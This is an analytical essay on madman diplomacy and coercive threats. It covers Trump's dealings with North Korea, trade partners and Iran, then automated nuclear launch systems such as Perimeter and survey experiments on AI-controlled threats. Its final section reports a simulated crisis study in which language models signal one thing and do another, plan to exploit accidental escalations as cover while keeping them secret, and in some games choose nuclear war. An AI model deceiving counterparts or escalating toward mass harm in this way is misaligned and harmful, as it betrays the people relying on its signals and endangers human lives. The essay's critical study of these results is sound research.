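Donald Trump complained during his 2016 campaign that American foreign policy was too predictable. In August 2017, after North Korea tested missiles, he threatened it with "fire and fury like the world has never seen", and in September he told the United Nations that he might have to "totally destroy" North Korea. He demanded that the country give up its nuclear weapons. In 2018 he reversed course, met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, in Singapore and spoke of their "special bond". A second summit, in Hanoi in 2019, ended early without a deal.

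Trump's supporters could point out that North Korea tested no nuclear weapons or intercontinental missiles for the next two years, and that Kim agreed to negotiate. A commentator on WNYC Studios said the Kim family had long provoked larger powers, knowing that nobody would really attack. If Trump's threats left Kim and China's president unsure whether he understood this pattern, the commentator explained, North Korea might provoke less and China might restrain it more.

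Seitz and Talmadge doubt that the threats caused the pause. North Korea may not have needed more tests at the time, or may have stopped to get a summit and see what it could gain. Kim said at the end of 2019 that he was no longer bound by the pause. North Korea resumed intercontinental missile tests in 2022 and has never given up its nuclear weapons.

They find all three problems in Trump's dealings with North Korea. Trump never settled what he meant by denuclearisation. His secretaries of state and defense repeatedly said that war wasn't the goal. The American Conservative's *The Pitfalls of Trump’s Predictable Bellicosity* notes that South Korea's president felt he had to insist publicly that the United States would not act without his government's consent. If Kim had disarmed, he would have had only Trump's word that the United States wouldn't attack him afterwards.

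The last of these probably mattered most, because it would have remained even if Trump had been clear and everyone had believed him. But almost any president would have faced it, because North Korea had spent decades building weapons it saw as protection against overthrow. Calmer American leaders had also failed to persuade it to give them up. The case therefore shows that acting mad didn't solve a very hard problem, but not whether it made the problem worse.

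### Tariffs

Trade disputes are a less dangerous test of madman diplomacy, since a tariff that goes wrong costs money and can be reversed. In April 2025, Trump announced steep tariffs on nearly every trading partner. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, defended the approach as "strategic uncertainty", which he explained as not telling the other side where you will end up.

This is an argument for hiding a move, not for seeming mad. A buyer at a market can hide the most they would pay without seeming insane. But secrecy is a disadvantage in a dispute where the other side has to decide what to offer. Seitz and Talmadge (2025) use Canada as the example in *Why Trump’s Madman Act Doesn’t Work*. Trump justified his tariffs on Canada by citing its defence spending, fentanyl smuggling and unfair trade, so Canadian officials couldn't tell which concession would end the dispute. They also had reason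 to doubt that any would, because Trump was reopening the North American trade agreement that he had made Canada renegotiate in his first term. In October 2025 he spoke of "mutual love" between the two countries, then raised tariffs further because the province of Ontario had paid for an advertisement in favour of free trade.

The results differed by target. Britain and the European Union made concessions. In July 2025 the EU accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most of its exports after Trump had threatened 30 per cent. China retaliated, and tariffs rose to 145 per cent on Chinese goods and 125 per cent on American goods before both governments cut them sharply in May. After another round of threats in the autumn, the two presidents agreed a one-year truce in Busan on 30 October.

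The British and European deals are the best evidence that defenders of the strategy have. Both partners quickly made concessions to a president they couldn't predict. Seitz and Talmadge answer that the concessions came from American economic strength, which any president would have had. They expect unpredictability to do badly against stronger partners, which they think include the European Union, but the EU's acceptance of the 15 per cent tariff doesn't fit that forecast well. Defenders can reply that earlier presidents had the same strength and didn't get these terms, but those presidents hadn't asked for them, so the comparison can't show whether the concessions came from Trump's unpredictability or simply from his making the demand.

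Trump's credibility suffered because he backed down, which had little to do with madness. He suspended most of the April tariffs after markets fell, and Wall Street traders began to joke that "Trump Always Chickens Out", or TACO. Seitz and Talmadge conclude that he was getting a reputation as reckless but still sensitive to costs. A target facing such a leader should hold out until the costs reach him rather than give in or panic, and China did roughly that. In February 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled that the emergency law behind most of these tariffs did not authorise them, which gave trading partners another reason to wait.

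### Iran

Trump's threats against Iran ended in war. In 2018 he withdrew from the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, although inspectors had certified that Iran was complying, and imposed severe sanctions to get a broader deal. In January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian commander. The secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said the killing was part of a strategy of "re-establishing deterrence". He argued that an adversary must see that you are willing to harm it as well as able to.

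Pompeo had a point about credibility. Few people expected Trump to risk killing Soleimani, and Iran's provocations in the Gulf and Iraq had eased by the late spring of 2020. But Iran had responded to the killing by firing missiles at bases in Iraq, injuring more than two dozen Americans, and many observers attributed the later calm to the pandemic and Iran's economic troubles. Trump had also called off a strike at the last minute in 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone. Over the same period, Iran expanded its nuclear work and made no concessions on missiles or the armed groups it supported abroad.

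The assurance problem is clearest in this case. Iran had complied with the 2015 agreement, and the sanctions came back anyway. Seitz and Talmadge argue that this left Iran with no reason to expect a new agreement to last.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran two days before planned talks between Iran and the United States. On 19 June the White House said that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack, and American bombers struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The misleading timetable may well have helped the pilots, but hiding a move from an enemy one has already decided to fight does nothing to make that enemy yield. It may even make yielding less likely next time, since a government attacked between rounds of talks will trust the next invitation less.

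The United States and Israel began a much larger campaign on 28 February 2026. In early April, while Iran was blocking the Strait of Hormuz, Trump threatened to destroy Iranian civilisation unless Iran reopened the strait by his deadline. The two sides agreed a two-week ceasefire hours before the deadline expired. Madman theory would predict this sequence, but Iran had by then endured more than five weeks of bombing and the closed strait was driving up oil prices, so both governments had other reasons to stop. The ceasefire also left unresolved the nuclear dispute that the threats had been about since 2018. Even if the last threat helped bring about the ceasefire, the earlier ones had failed, because a coercive threat is supposed to make war unnecessary.

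### Telling everyone about it

Nixon kept his pretence of madness to himself, but Trump publicized his. According to Foreign Policy's *Does the Madman Theory Actually Work?* (2025), Trump advertised in his first campaign that he was willing to be a little crazy and a little unpredictable, and in 2017 the press reported that he had urged his staff to portray him as a "crazy guy". An obvious objection is that a leader who tells his audience he is acting mad reveals that he is sane.

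A leader who boasts that he plays crazy to get better deals can undo his own threat, as the earlier arithmetic shows. Suppose the target puts the chance that he is a madman at 15 per cent and would yield at anything above 10. If half of all pretenders would boast like this but only one in ten real madmen would, the target should lower its estimate to about 3 per cent after hearing the boast, and defy him.

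The objection applies only to feigned irrationality, since random play and threats with known odds both still work after they are announced. Even a supposed madman's actions can count for more than his boasts. An opponent who has heard Trump call himself unpredictable has also seen him order the killing of Soleimani, and may reasonably wonder whether the unpredictability is still an act.

Overusing the madman pose may do more harm than being candid about it. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that the pose works only when it is exceptional. On this account, Nixon looked dangerous because the American government normally looked controlled and because Soviet leaders were cautious and feared a miscalculation. Threats that arrive daily on social media, where people mock and reinterpret them within minutes, become noise. The argument about repetition is persuasive, and it matches Wong's finding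 that anger counts for more in leaders who seldom show it. But Nixon is an awkward example, because his alert seems to have caused little fear.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Seitz and Talmadge say that madman behaviour "rarely, if ever, generates success", but their cases support a weaker claim. All the leaders they chose are famous for threats that ended in a public crisis, so their cases, like the statistics, leave out quiet concessions. They also leave out Hitler, who got the Sudetenland.

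The demands were also unusually ambitious. Suppose ordinary leaders get their way on demands like these 10 per cent of the time, and seeming mad doubles the rate to 20 per cent. Five attempts would still all fail about 33 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent if seeming mad made no difference. Five failures are therefore only weak evidence against the claim that seeming mad doubles the success rate. The real cases are even weaker evidence than five independent trials would be, because several involve the same president and the later targets had watched the earlier attempts.

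It is also hard to tell what caused each result. Seitz and Talmadge credit American power when Britain concedes to Trump, but they blame the madman tactics when North Korea refuses, though North Korea's power to retaliate could explain the refusal just as well. The three problems are also so broad that almost any failed threat will fit at least one of them in hindsight. To use them as a test, one would have to predict which problem a given threat will run into.

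These cases are more useful for showing at which step a threat failed, and the quality of the evidence varies with the step. The evidence for the signalling failure of 1969 comes from orders, diaries and an intelligence report from the time. Claims about assurance mostly rest on inferences about what a closed government was thinking, and Seitz and Talmadge admit that they can't prove what Kim feared. Kissinger's papers at the Library of Congress stay closed until November 2028, five years after his death. They may settle what the White House meant by the alert, but only Soviet and Vietnamese records, which Burr and Kimball also couldn't see, could settle how Moscow and Hanoi interpreted it.

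## Handing a nuclear threat to a machine

Soviet officials discounted Nixon's threats because they expected him to weigh the consequences before acting. A leader with that problem can try to seem mad, or he can hand the decision to someone who will carry out the threat whatever the consequences, and make sure the opponent knows.

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes two ways an agent can strengthen a commitment. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change and let the other side see them. The agent can also have its own reasons to follow through. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. *The Strategy of Conflict* adds the example of hiring thugs to collect extortion money. The victims believe a thug will do things the employer might be unwilling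 to do.

*Nations have been known to bluff*, a post of extracts from Schelling on the blog Isegoria, describes proposals to give nuclear weapons to German troops, on the grounds that Germans would be less reluctant than Americans to use them and that Soviet leaders knew it. Others proposed letting military commanders decide whether to use them. Schelling thought part of the motive was to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, "or at least to make it look that way to the enemy".

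Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances. But an officer may hesitate, just as a president may. Pauly and McDermott's objection that somebody still has to choose to use the weapons therefore applies to every human delegate, though not to a machine that launches by itself.

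### The doomsday machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn described a computer connected to sensors across the United States and to a device able to kill everyone on earth. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. Nobody would have to order a pointless retaliation after deterrence had failed, so an enemy would have no reason to hope that the Americans would lose their nerve.

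Kahn thought the machine would be frightening and persuasive, but he rejected it. It would kill too many people if it failed to deter, and nobody could stop it.

Kahn also imagined a version that would deter smaller provocations. The United States would publish a detailed list of forbidden acts, and the computer would destroy the world if it detected one. This seems to counter salami tactics, because the list would include each small provocation. Kahn objected that the first disagreement about what the list meant would be fatal, and that the Soviet Union would rush to build a machine with its own list.

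### Certain punishment and false alarms

Automating a threat can make it more credible by making punishment more certain if the target defies it. But a sensor or program may also fail and trigger punishment that nobody chose, even though the target has done nothing wrong.

Take the target from the earlier models, which gains 1 from unpunished defiance and loses *X* from punishment. Suppose the machine launches with probability *d* if the target defies the threat and probability *f* if it complies. Defying is worth (1 − *d*) − *dX* on average, and complying costs *fX*. The target therefore yields only if

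*d*(1 + *X*) − *fX* > 1.

Let *X* be 9. If the target thinks a human leader would punish defiance only one time in 20, and never by mistake, the left side is 0.5 and the target defies. With a machine that always punishes defiance and never launches by mistake, the left side is 10 and the target yields. No threat works if a launch is as likely after compliance as after defiance.

False alarms also harm the threatener when the threat works. As with Schelling's accidents, a threat that the target always obeys is worth making only if *f*, the chance of a mistaken launch, is below 1/(1 + *Y*), where *Y* is the threatener's own loss from a launch. When *Y* is 999, the total chance of a mistaken launch while the machine is on must stay below one in a thousand. If the chance is one in 10,000 each day, the threat is worth about 0.30 over a week but about −2.0 over 30 days.

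Schelling's roulette box also endangers both sides, but it pressures the enemy because it stops when the enemy complies. A launch system can work the same way in compellence, if the threatener switches it off once the target complies. In deterrence, the target complies by continuing to do nothing, so the system has to stay on. The risk of a false alarm then lasts as long as the threat does and gives the target no extra reason to comply.

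### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, during the Cold War. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it would have responded to an attack:

1. Someone had to turn the system on.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors then watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
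4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

A person therefore still chose when to activate Perimeter, and the official in the bunker chose whether to launch. The machine automated the transfer of authority, which makes Perimeter closer to the delegation that Schelling discussed than to Kahn's computer. An American planner who knew about Perimeter could still have hoped that the official would refuse to launch.

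Perimeter also required stronger evidence than most early-warning systems do. A false radar signal could not have triggered it, because it needed both an explosion on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with Moscow.

Perimeter was a poor deterrent because the Soviet Union kept it secret, like the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. In a 2009 *Wired* article based on interviews with people who had worked on Soviet weapons, Nicholas Thompson suggested that it was built partly to restrain Soviet leaders. If they knew that retaliation would follow even if they died, they could wait when they got an ambiguous warning.

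### An automated threat over Estonia

No government has openly used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz had no cases to study. They ran three survey experiments in Britain instead and registered their predictions in advance.

Their scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a fellow NATO member that Britain has a duty to help defend. Respondents first read a version in which Putin publicly warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them, but doesn't say what will happen if NATO does.

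They then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In the human-controlled version, Putin makes the final decision. In the automated version, an AI system launches the weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detect the missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated one they have also confirmed that the system is on.

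The first study, in September 2023, had 800 respondents from the British public, about half assigned to each explicit threat. Making the threat explicit had a large effect by itself. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

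Respondents put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when a computer controlled the launch than when Putin did. Twenty per cent strongly opposed crossing the line under the computer-controlled threat, compared with 10.9 per cent under the human-controlled one. Respondents also thought Russia was more likely to use nuclear weapons by mistake under the computer-controlled threat, even if NATO stayed behind the line, putting the chance more than 13 points higher.

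According to the formula above, those two increases should nearly cancel out. Raising *d* by 12.3 points and *f* by 13 raises the left side by only 0.06 when *X* is 9, and lowers it when *X* is above about 18. Automation made crossing the line and holding back look more dangerous by about the same amount. Opposition to crossing rose anyway, perhaps because people were responding to how frightening the situation was rather than to how much safer obedience would make them. Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that higher credibility accounts for just over a quarter of automation's effect on respondents' willingness to cross the line.

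They suggest that fear of accidents could help one government coerce another, since brinkmanship works by making the target feel at risk. That would follow if backing down got the machine switched off, but the scenario includes no such promise to NATO.

Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the vague warning, they made respondents see Russia as more threatening, increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation didn't significantly increase these effects, possibly because the explicit threat had already shifted opinion about as far as it would go.

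### A harder test, and members of Parliament

In the first study, respondents read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. A real system might include an override, so in February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment on about 1,060 people without the sentences about who had the final say. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible. They were also somewhat less willing to cross the line, but this difference was no longer statistically significant.

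A group of 117 members of Parliament read the same milder wording in October 2024. Because the sample was small, each member read both explicit threats, in random order.

| Members of Parliament | Vague warning | Human-controlled threat | Automated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
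| Perceived chance of mistaken nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automating the threat had no clear effect on how likely members thought Russia was to carry it out, or on how likely they thought an accident was. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a net change of about ten people in a sample of this size.

This is a problem for the theory, which predicts that automation works by making a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. Members may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. With nuclear war at stake, that extra doubt may have made them cautious. Or they may have thought that voters would forgive them more readily for giving in to an unprecedented machine than to an ordinary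 threat.

The study didn't test either explanation. If members were worried about the unknown, the effect may fade as people get used to military AI. If they wanted an excuse, a government could gain from automating a threat even when nobody finds it more credible, because automation makes surrender easier for the threatened government to defend at home.

The members' answers also suggest that they doubted Russia's promise to spare NATO if it stayed out. When humans controlled the threat, the members put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 per cent if NATO crossed Russia's line and 26.3 per cent if it didn't. Staying out therefore lowered the perceived risk by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 11 when the threat was automated. That difference is too small to mean much, and in both cases the members still saw a large risk even if NATO stayed out.

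### What the survey leaves out

In the scenario, respondents' own intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automated system existed, so respondents didn't have to decide whether it did. Schwartz and Horowitz designed it this way to compare strong versions of both threats. Their results therefore apply to a threatener who has already proved that its system exists.

Even so, members put the chance of a launch at only about 39 per cent. If they had believed that the machine was on, would detect NATO's aircraft and couldn't be overruled, their estimate should have been close to 100 per cent. They may have expected the system to fail or Putin to override it, which the milder wording allowed. So the experiment doesn't really test a threat that its targets regard as certain.

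The automated version may also have changed what people thought of Putin. Someone who lets a computer start a nuclear war looks reckless, and respondents may have backed away because of that as much as because the threat was automated. The experiment can't separate the effect of tying his hands from the effect of a reputation for madness.

The study's design and statistics also give reasons for caution. Reading the threats side by side may have drawn members' attention to the difference between them, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which this kind of design had little effect on the results. They also tested only for changes in the predicted direction. Automation's effect on the seven-point scale has a *p*-value of about 0.04, which would be about 0.08 in a test for changes in either direction.

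### Why a rival would believe the machine exists

A government that wants to use an automated threat has to convince its rival that the machine exists, that it is on, and that nobody will turn it off in time. Schwartz and Horowitz concede in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that verifying this would be extremely hard. Political leaders don't like giving up control of important decisions, so others will doubt that they have done it. The government could show its rival the program as proof, but the rival could then look for ways to disable the system or to act without triggering the sensors.

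Showing that a machine exists is also not enough, because most governments would want a way to stop it, and an opponent that knows about the off switch can wait for the leader to use it. A very fast machine partly solves this because it launches before anyone can intervene, but this also means that nobody can catch a false alarm in time.

If automated threats work, governments have an incentive to claim falsely that they have such machines. Suppose one government in 20 would really build one and announce it, and half of the others would falsely claim to have one. A target that hears the claim should then think it has about a 9.5 per cent chance of being true. That is just below the 10 per cent needed to make the target yield when *X* is 9, but well above the 1 per cent needed when *X* is 99. A bluff can therefore win the same concession as a real machine, without the risk of a mistaken launch.

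Schwartz and Horowitz similarly argue that targets don't have to be certain the claim is true, and they list several things that could make it more believable. Recent progress in AI makes such a system technically plausible. A leader who is losing a war may seem desperate enough to use one, and an autocrat known to distrust his generals may prefer a computer. Leaders who announce such a system also risk their reputation, because nobody will believe their next claim if they are caught lying. Spies and intercepted messages might also show whether the claim is true.

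These arguments make bluffing harder in the long run, but they don't help much in the first crisis. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute, also warns that if states automate their nuclear command systems to signal that any attack could escalate, they may make a crisis less stable, because such a posture is hard to demonstrate beforehand. An opponent who doesn't believe the system is automated will act as if it isn't, and may trigger it.

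### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They worried that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave less time to respond to a first strike, so an enemy might hope to destroy the American leadership and its communications before anyone could order retaliation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional time for a decision at roughly 15 to 30 minutes and says hypersonic weapons reduce it to less than 10.

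This is a different problem from the one that Schelling's threats were meant to solve. Few people doubt that a country would want to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but Lowther and McGiffin worried that it might not be able to. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz recommend making nuclear forces harder to destroy, which reduces the need for an automatic response. That only works if communications also survive, because intact missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch.

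The most serious objection to the proposal is that the machine could launch by mistake. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm and didn't pass the warning on. A machine built to launch on such a warning would have started a war. Perimeter would not have launched, because no bomb had exploded. A dead hand can wait for proof of an attack, or it can launch before the enemy's missiles land. The less time a government thinks it has, the more it will be drawn to the faster design, which depends on the kind of signal that was wrong in 1983.

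Supporters of AI in early warning expect better software to reduce false alarms, and it may. But a system would have very little data on nuclear war to learn from. Schwartz and Horowitz also describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selective information that confirmed their fears, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in November 1983.

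Rivals could also attack the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which some groups of officers, officials and academics had a secret way to disrupt their opponent's nuclear command system, and many used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. An enemy that thinks it can disable a dead hand may therefore be more likely to strike first, which the dead hand was supposed to prevent.

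AI Frontiers argues that the debate is unrealistic, because no leader would give up the most important decision of their life. Autocrats are even less inclined than elected leaders to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that in the United States, nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, planning and office work.

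Perimeter partly supports this argument, since Soviet leaders gave up the decision only for the case where they were dead. But it also shows that leaders will build such a system if they fear a surprise attack enough. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate a launch, and expect the temptation to be greatest for those who fear losing their command system or are already losing a conventional war. Those leaders would also have the least time to test a system properly.

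### Pledges and laws

China, France, Britain and the United States have made policy commitments to limit the role of AI in nuclear command. Schwartz and Horowitz's list of countries with such commitments doesn't include Russia, which built Perimeter, or India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". After Xi met Donald Trump in September 2026, the Chinese government said more broadly in its summary that AI "must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the two governments also agreed to hold further talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of these arrangements includes verification or enforcement.

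Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to say they won't let algorithms launch nuclear weapons, but haven't made a formal commitment. The prospects for a treaty are poor. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and a review conference on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus.

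American law is also incomplete. The annual defence act for 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*) states that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but this is a statement of policy, not a ban. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next defence act that would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the act, while the Senate's was still the committee's draft (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

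Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, sees a growing consensus that machines must not replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons, but finds no agreed definitions or ways to hold anyone to account. He wants the main nuclear states to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment. The definitions matter because a government could argue that Perimeter kept a human in control by leaving the final choice to an official in a bunker.

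Schwartz and Horowitz also favour a binding agreement, though they admit that compliance might be impossible to verify. That problem may matter less for coercive threats than in most arms control. A secret machine can't frighten anyone into a concession, so a government that wants to use one has to announce it, which would reveal that it had broken the agreement. The agreement would be much weaker against a defensive system like Perimeter, which a government can rely on even if it keeps it secret.

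Bans on automated launch also don't cover other uses of AI. The Senate committee's draft omits a ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Even if a president makes every nuclear decision personally, a language model could still write the list of options. Kimball warns that commanders under pressure may get menus of options generated by software, and may trust the software over their own judgment.

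## How language models threaten in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that language models already advise human strategists, though nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos. Several researchers have put such models in charge of imaginary countries to see what they would recommend.

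*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early, now dated study in which five models went through a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes nuclear, in no predictable pattern. Payne's later experiment is more useful here because it recorded what each model announced as well as what it did.

### A tournament with signals and accidents

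Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models lead rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both models went through the same steps:

1. Each assessed the situation, including how far it could trust its opponent.
2. Each forecast the opponent's next action.
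3. Each chose a public signal of what it intended to do, and an action that didn't have to match.
4. Both actions took effect at once. Neither model saw the other's signal or action before choosing.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne gave each step a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in value. A side won outright if its territorial lead grew large enough. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end won.

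A signal reached the opponent only after both sides had acted, so it couldn't change the opponent's move that turn and could influence later moves only through the sender's reputation. Each model saw a record of its opponent's last five signals and actions, and serious betrayals stayed on the record for longer.

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the lowest of which was announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that the escalation was accidental.

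### Three reputations

The table leaves the three self-play games out of the wins.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| All wins | 8 of 12 (67%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Action matched signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Opponents rated its signals highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
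| Turns on which it treated unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |

Gemini came closest to practicing madman theory. In its private reasoning during a game against Claude, it wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." It went further than its signals about as often as it fell short of them, so opponents couldn't correct for its exaggerations. It was also the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike.

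Claude's signals matched 84 per cent of its milder actions, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its most severe ones went further than it had announced. Payne reads this as a plan to build trust when little was at stake and exploit it later. Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never started an all-out nuclear war.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it. It behaved very differently with a deadline. On turn 18 of one game, it signalled a nuclear threat but took only conventional action. Gemini then predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces, but on turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war.

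Payne describes this as turning a reputation for restraint into a weapon. However, it worked by surprise, as did the misleading timetable before the American strikes on Iran, so it was a hidden move and not a threat.

### Accidents as a madman signal

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in all. The prompts invited the models to consider telling the opponent about the accidents, but none ever did. Some wrote about exploiting them instead. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that it "provides a 'madman' window", since the opponent might now expect GPT-5.2 to escalate unpredictably. Gemini planned to use the same impression to hold on to territory. Claude once wrote that it hoped an accident would provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move, and another time that it worried one had exposed its reluctance to escalate on purpose.

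The models tried to use accidents to build a reputation. Schelling expected an accident to put pressure on the target by making it fear another, a fear it could remove by giving way. In Payne's games, opponents took accidents for deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 noted its opponent's "consistent escalation bias" and unreliable signals. An opponent who draws that conclusion has little reason to think backing down would make it safer.

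Admitting the accident might not have helped either, because a model that had attacked on purpose would have the same reason to call the attack a mistake. The models' reasoning shows that they considered using accidents as a madman signal, but it doesn't show that the signal helped them.

The accidents also make the models look more deceptive than they were. Each one raised an action by at least 50 points, enough for Payne to count it as exceeding the signal. His published rates imply roughly 105 such cases in the tournament, so as many as 46 of them may have been accidents. Claude's apparent strategy of building trust first is also doubtful because Payne groups its turns by the severity of the action, and a turn is more likely to be in the severe group if the action exceeded the signal. Some of the pattern would therefore appear even without such a strategy.

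*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post criticising the study, points out that accidents in the simulation could only escalate a crisis, and that they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Payne's totals attribute both wars to GPT-5.2, although the model had chosen a less severe action each time.

### Whether the threats worked

Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at or above a tactical nuclear strike, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 4 cases out of 28, or 14 per cent, in another. In his essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne attaches the 25 per cent figure to tactical strikes. Opponents de-escalated at a similar rate, 27 per cent, after the 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". No model chose any of the eight options that involved concessions, even when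 it was losing badly.

Judging whether nuclear threats helped or hurt requires comparing these figures with how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary actions in similar positions. If an opponent's next action were equally likely to be milder, harsher or the same, it would be milder a third of the time even without a threat.

The scoring also discouraged yielding, because a model that answered a nuclear action with something milder lost territory. A concession couldn't make the yielding side safe, since the game continued until one side took a decisive lead or surrendered, both sides launched all-out nuclear war, or the last turn ended. Threats in these games therefore came with no assurance for a side that yielded, and the theory predicts that such threats will fail.

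More basically, the contest wasn't a game of chicken. Payne describes the territory score as zero-sum, with one side's gain always equal to the other's loss. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but one side still won. Both suffered disaster only if they chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Carrying out a nuclear threat often helped the threatener win, so the credibility problem that Schelling and Ellsberg tried to solve was much smaller here. But the prompts described nuclear war as catastrophic, and the models may have responded to that as well as to the score.

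### Did erratic play fail?

Gemini's erratic play in the tournament made its opponents distrust it. They rated its signals "not credible" 21 per cent of the time, compared with 8 or 9 per cent for the other two models. They rated its resolve, meaning its willingness to follow through on its stated aims, highly credible only 26 per cent of the time. A madman wants opponents to doubt his judgment but believe his threats, whereas Gemini's opponents doubted both. This fits McManus's argument that the most effective madman is predictable about what happens if he is defied.

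It's less clear that Gemini lost games because it was erratic. It won 4 of its 12 games, and a player with an even chance of winning each game would win four or fewer about 19 per cent of the time. Gemini won three of its six games against GPT-5.2 but only one of six against Claude, so its poor record comes mostly from one opponent. In games with deadlines, Gemini won 38 per cent and Claude won 33 per cent.

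Gemini's reputation as a madman also came partly from Payne's character descriptions. Payne based the two leaders loosely on the Cold War. He described one of them, Premier Beta, to the model playing him as unpredictable, dramatic and "intuitive with bravado", and to the opponent as erratic. Gemini repeated the phrase about bravado when it explained its strategy. GPT-5.2, assessing Gemini on the third turn of a game, cited the "leadership profile" as evidence of erratic gestures.

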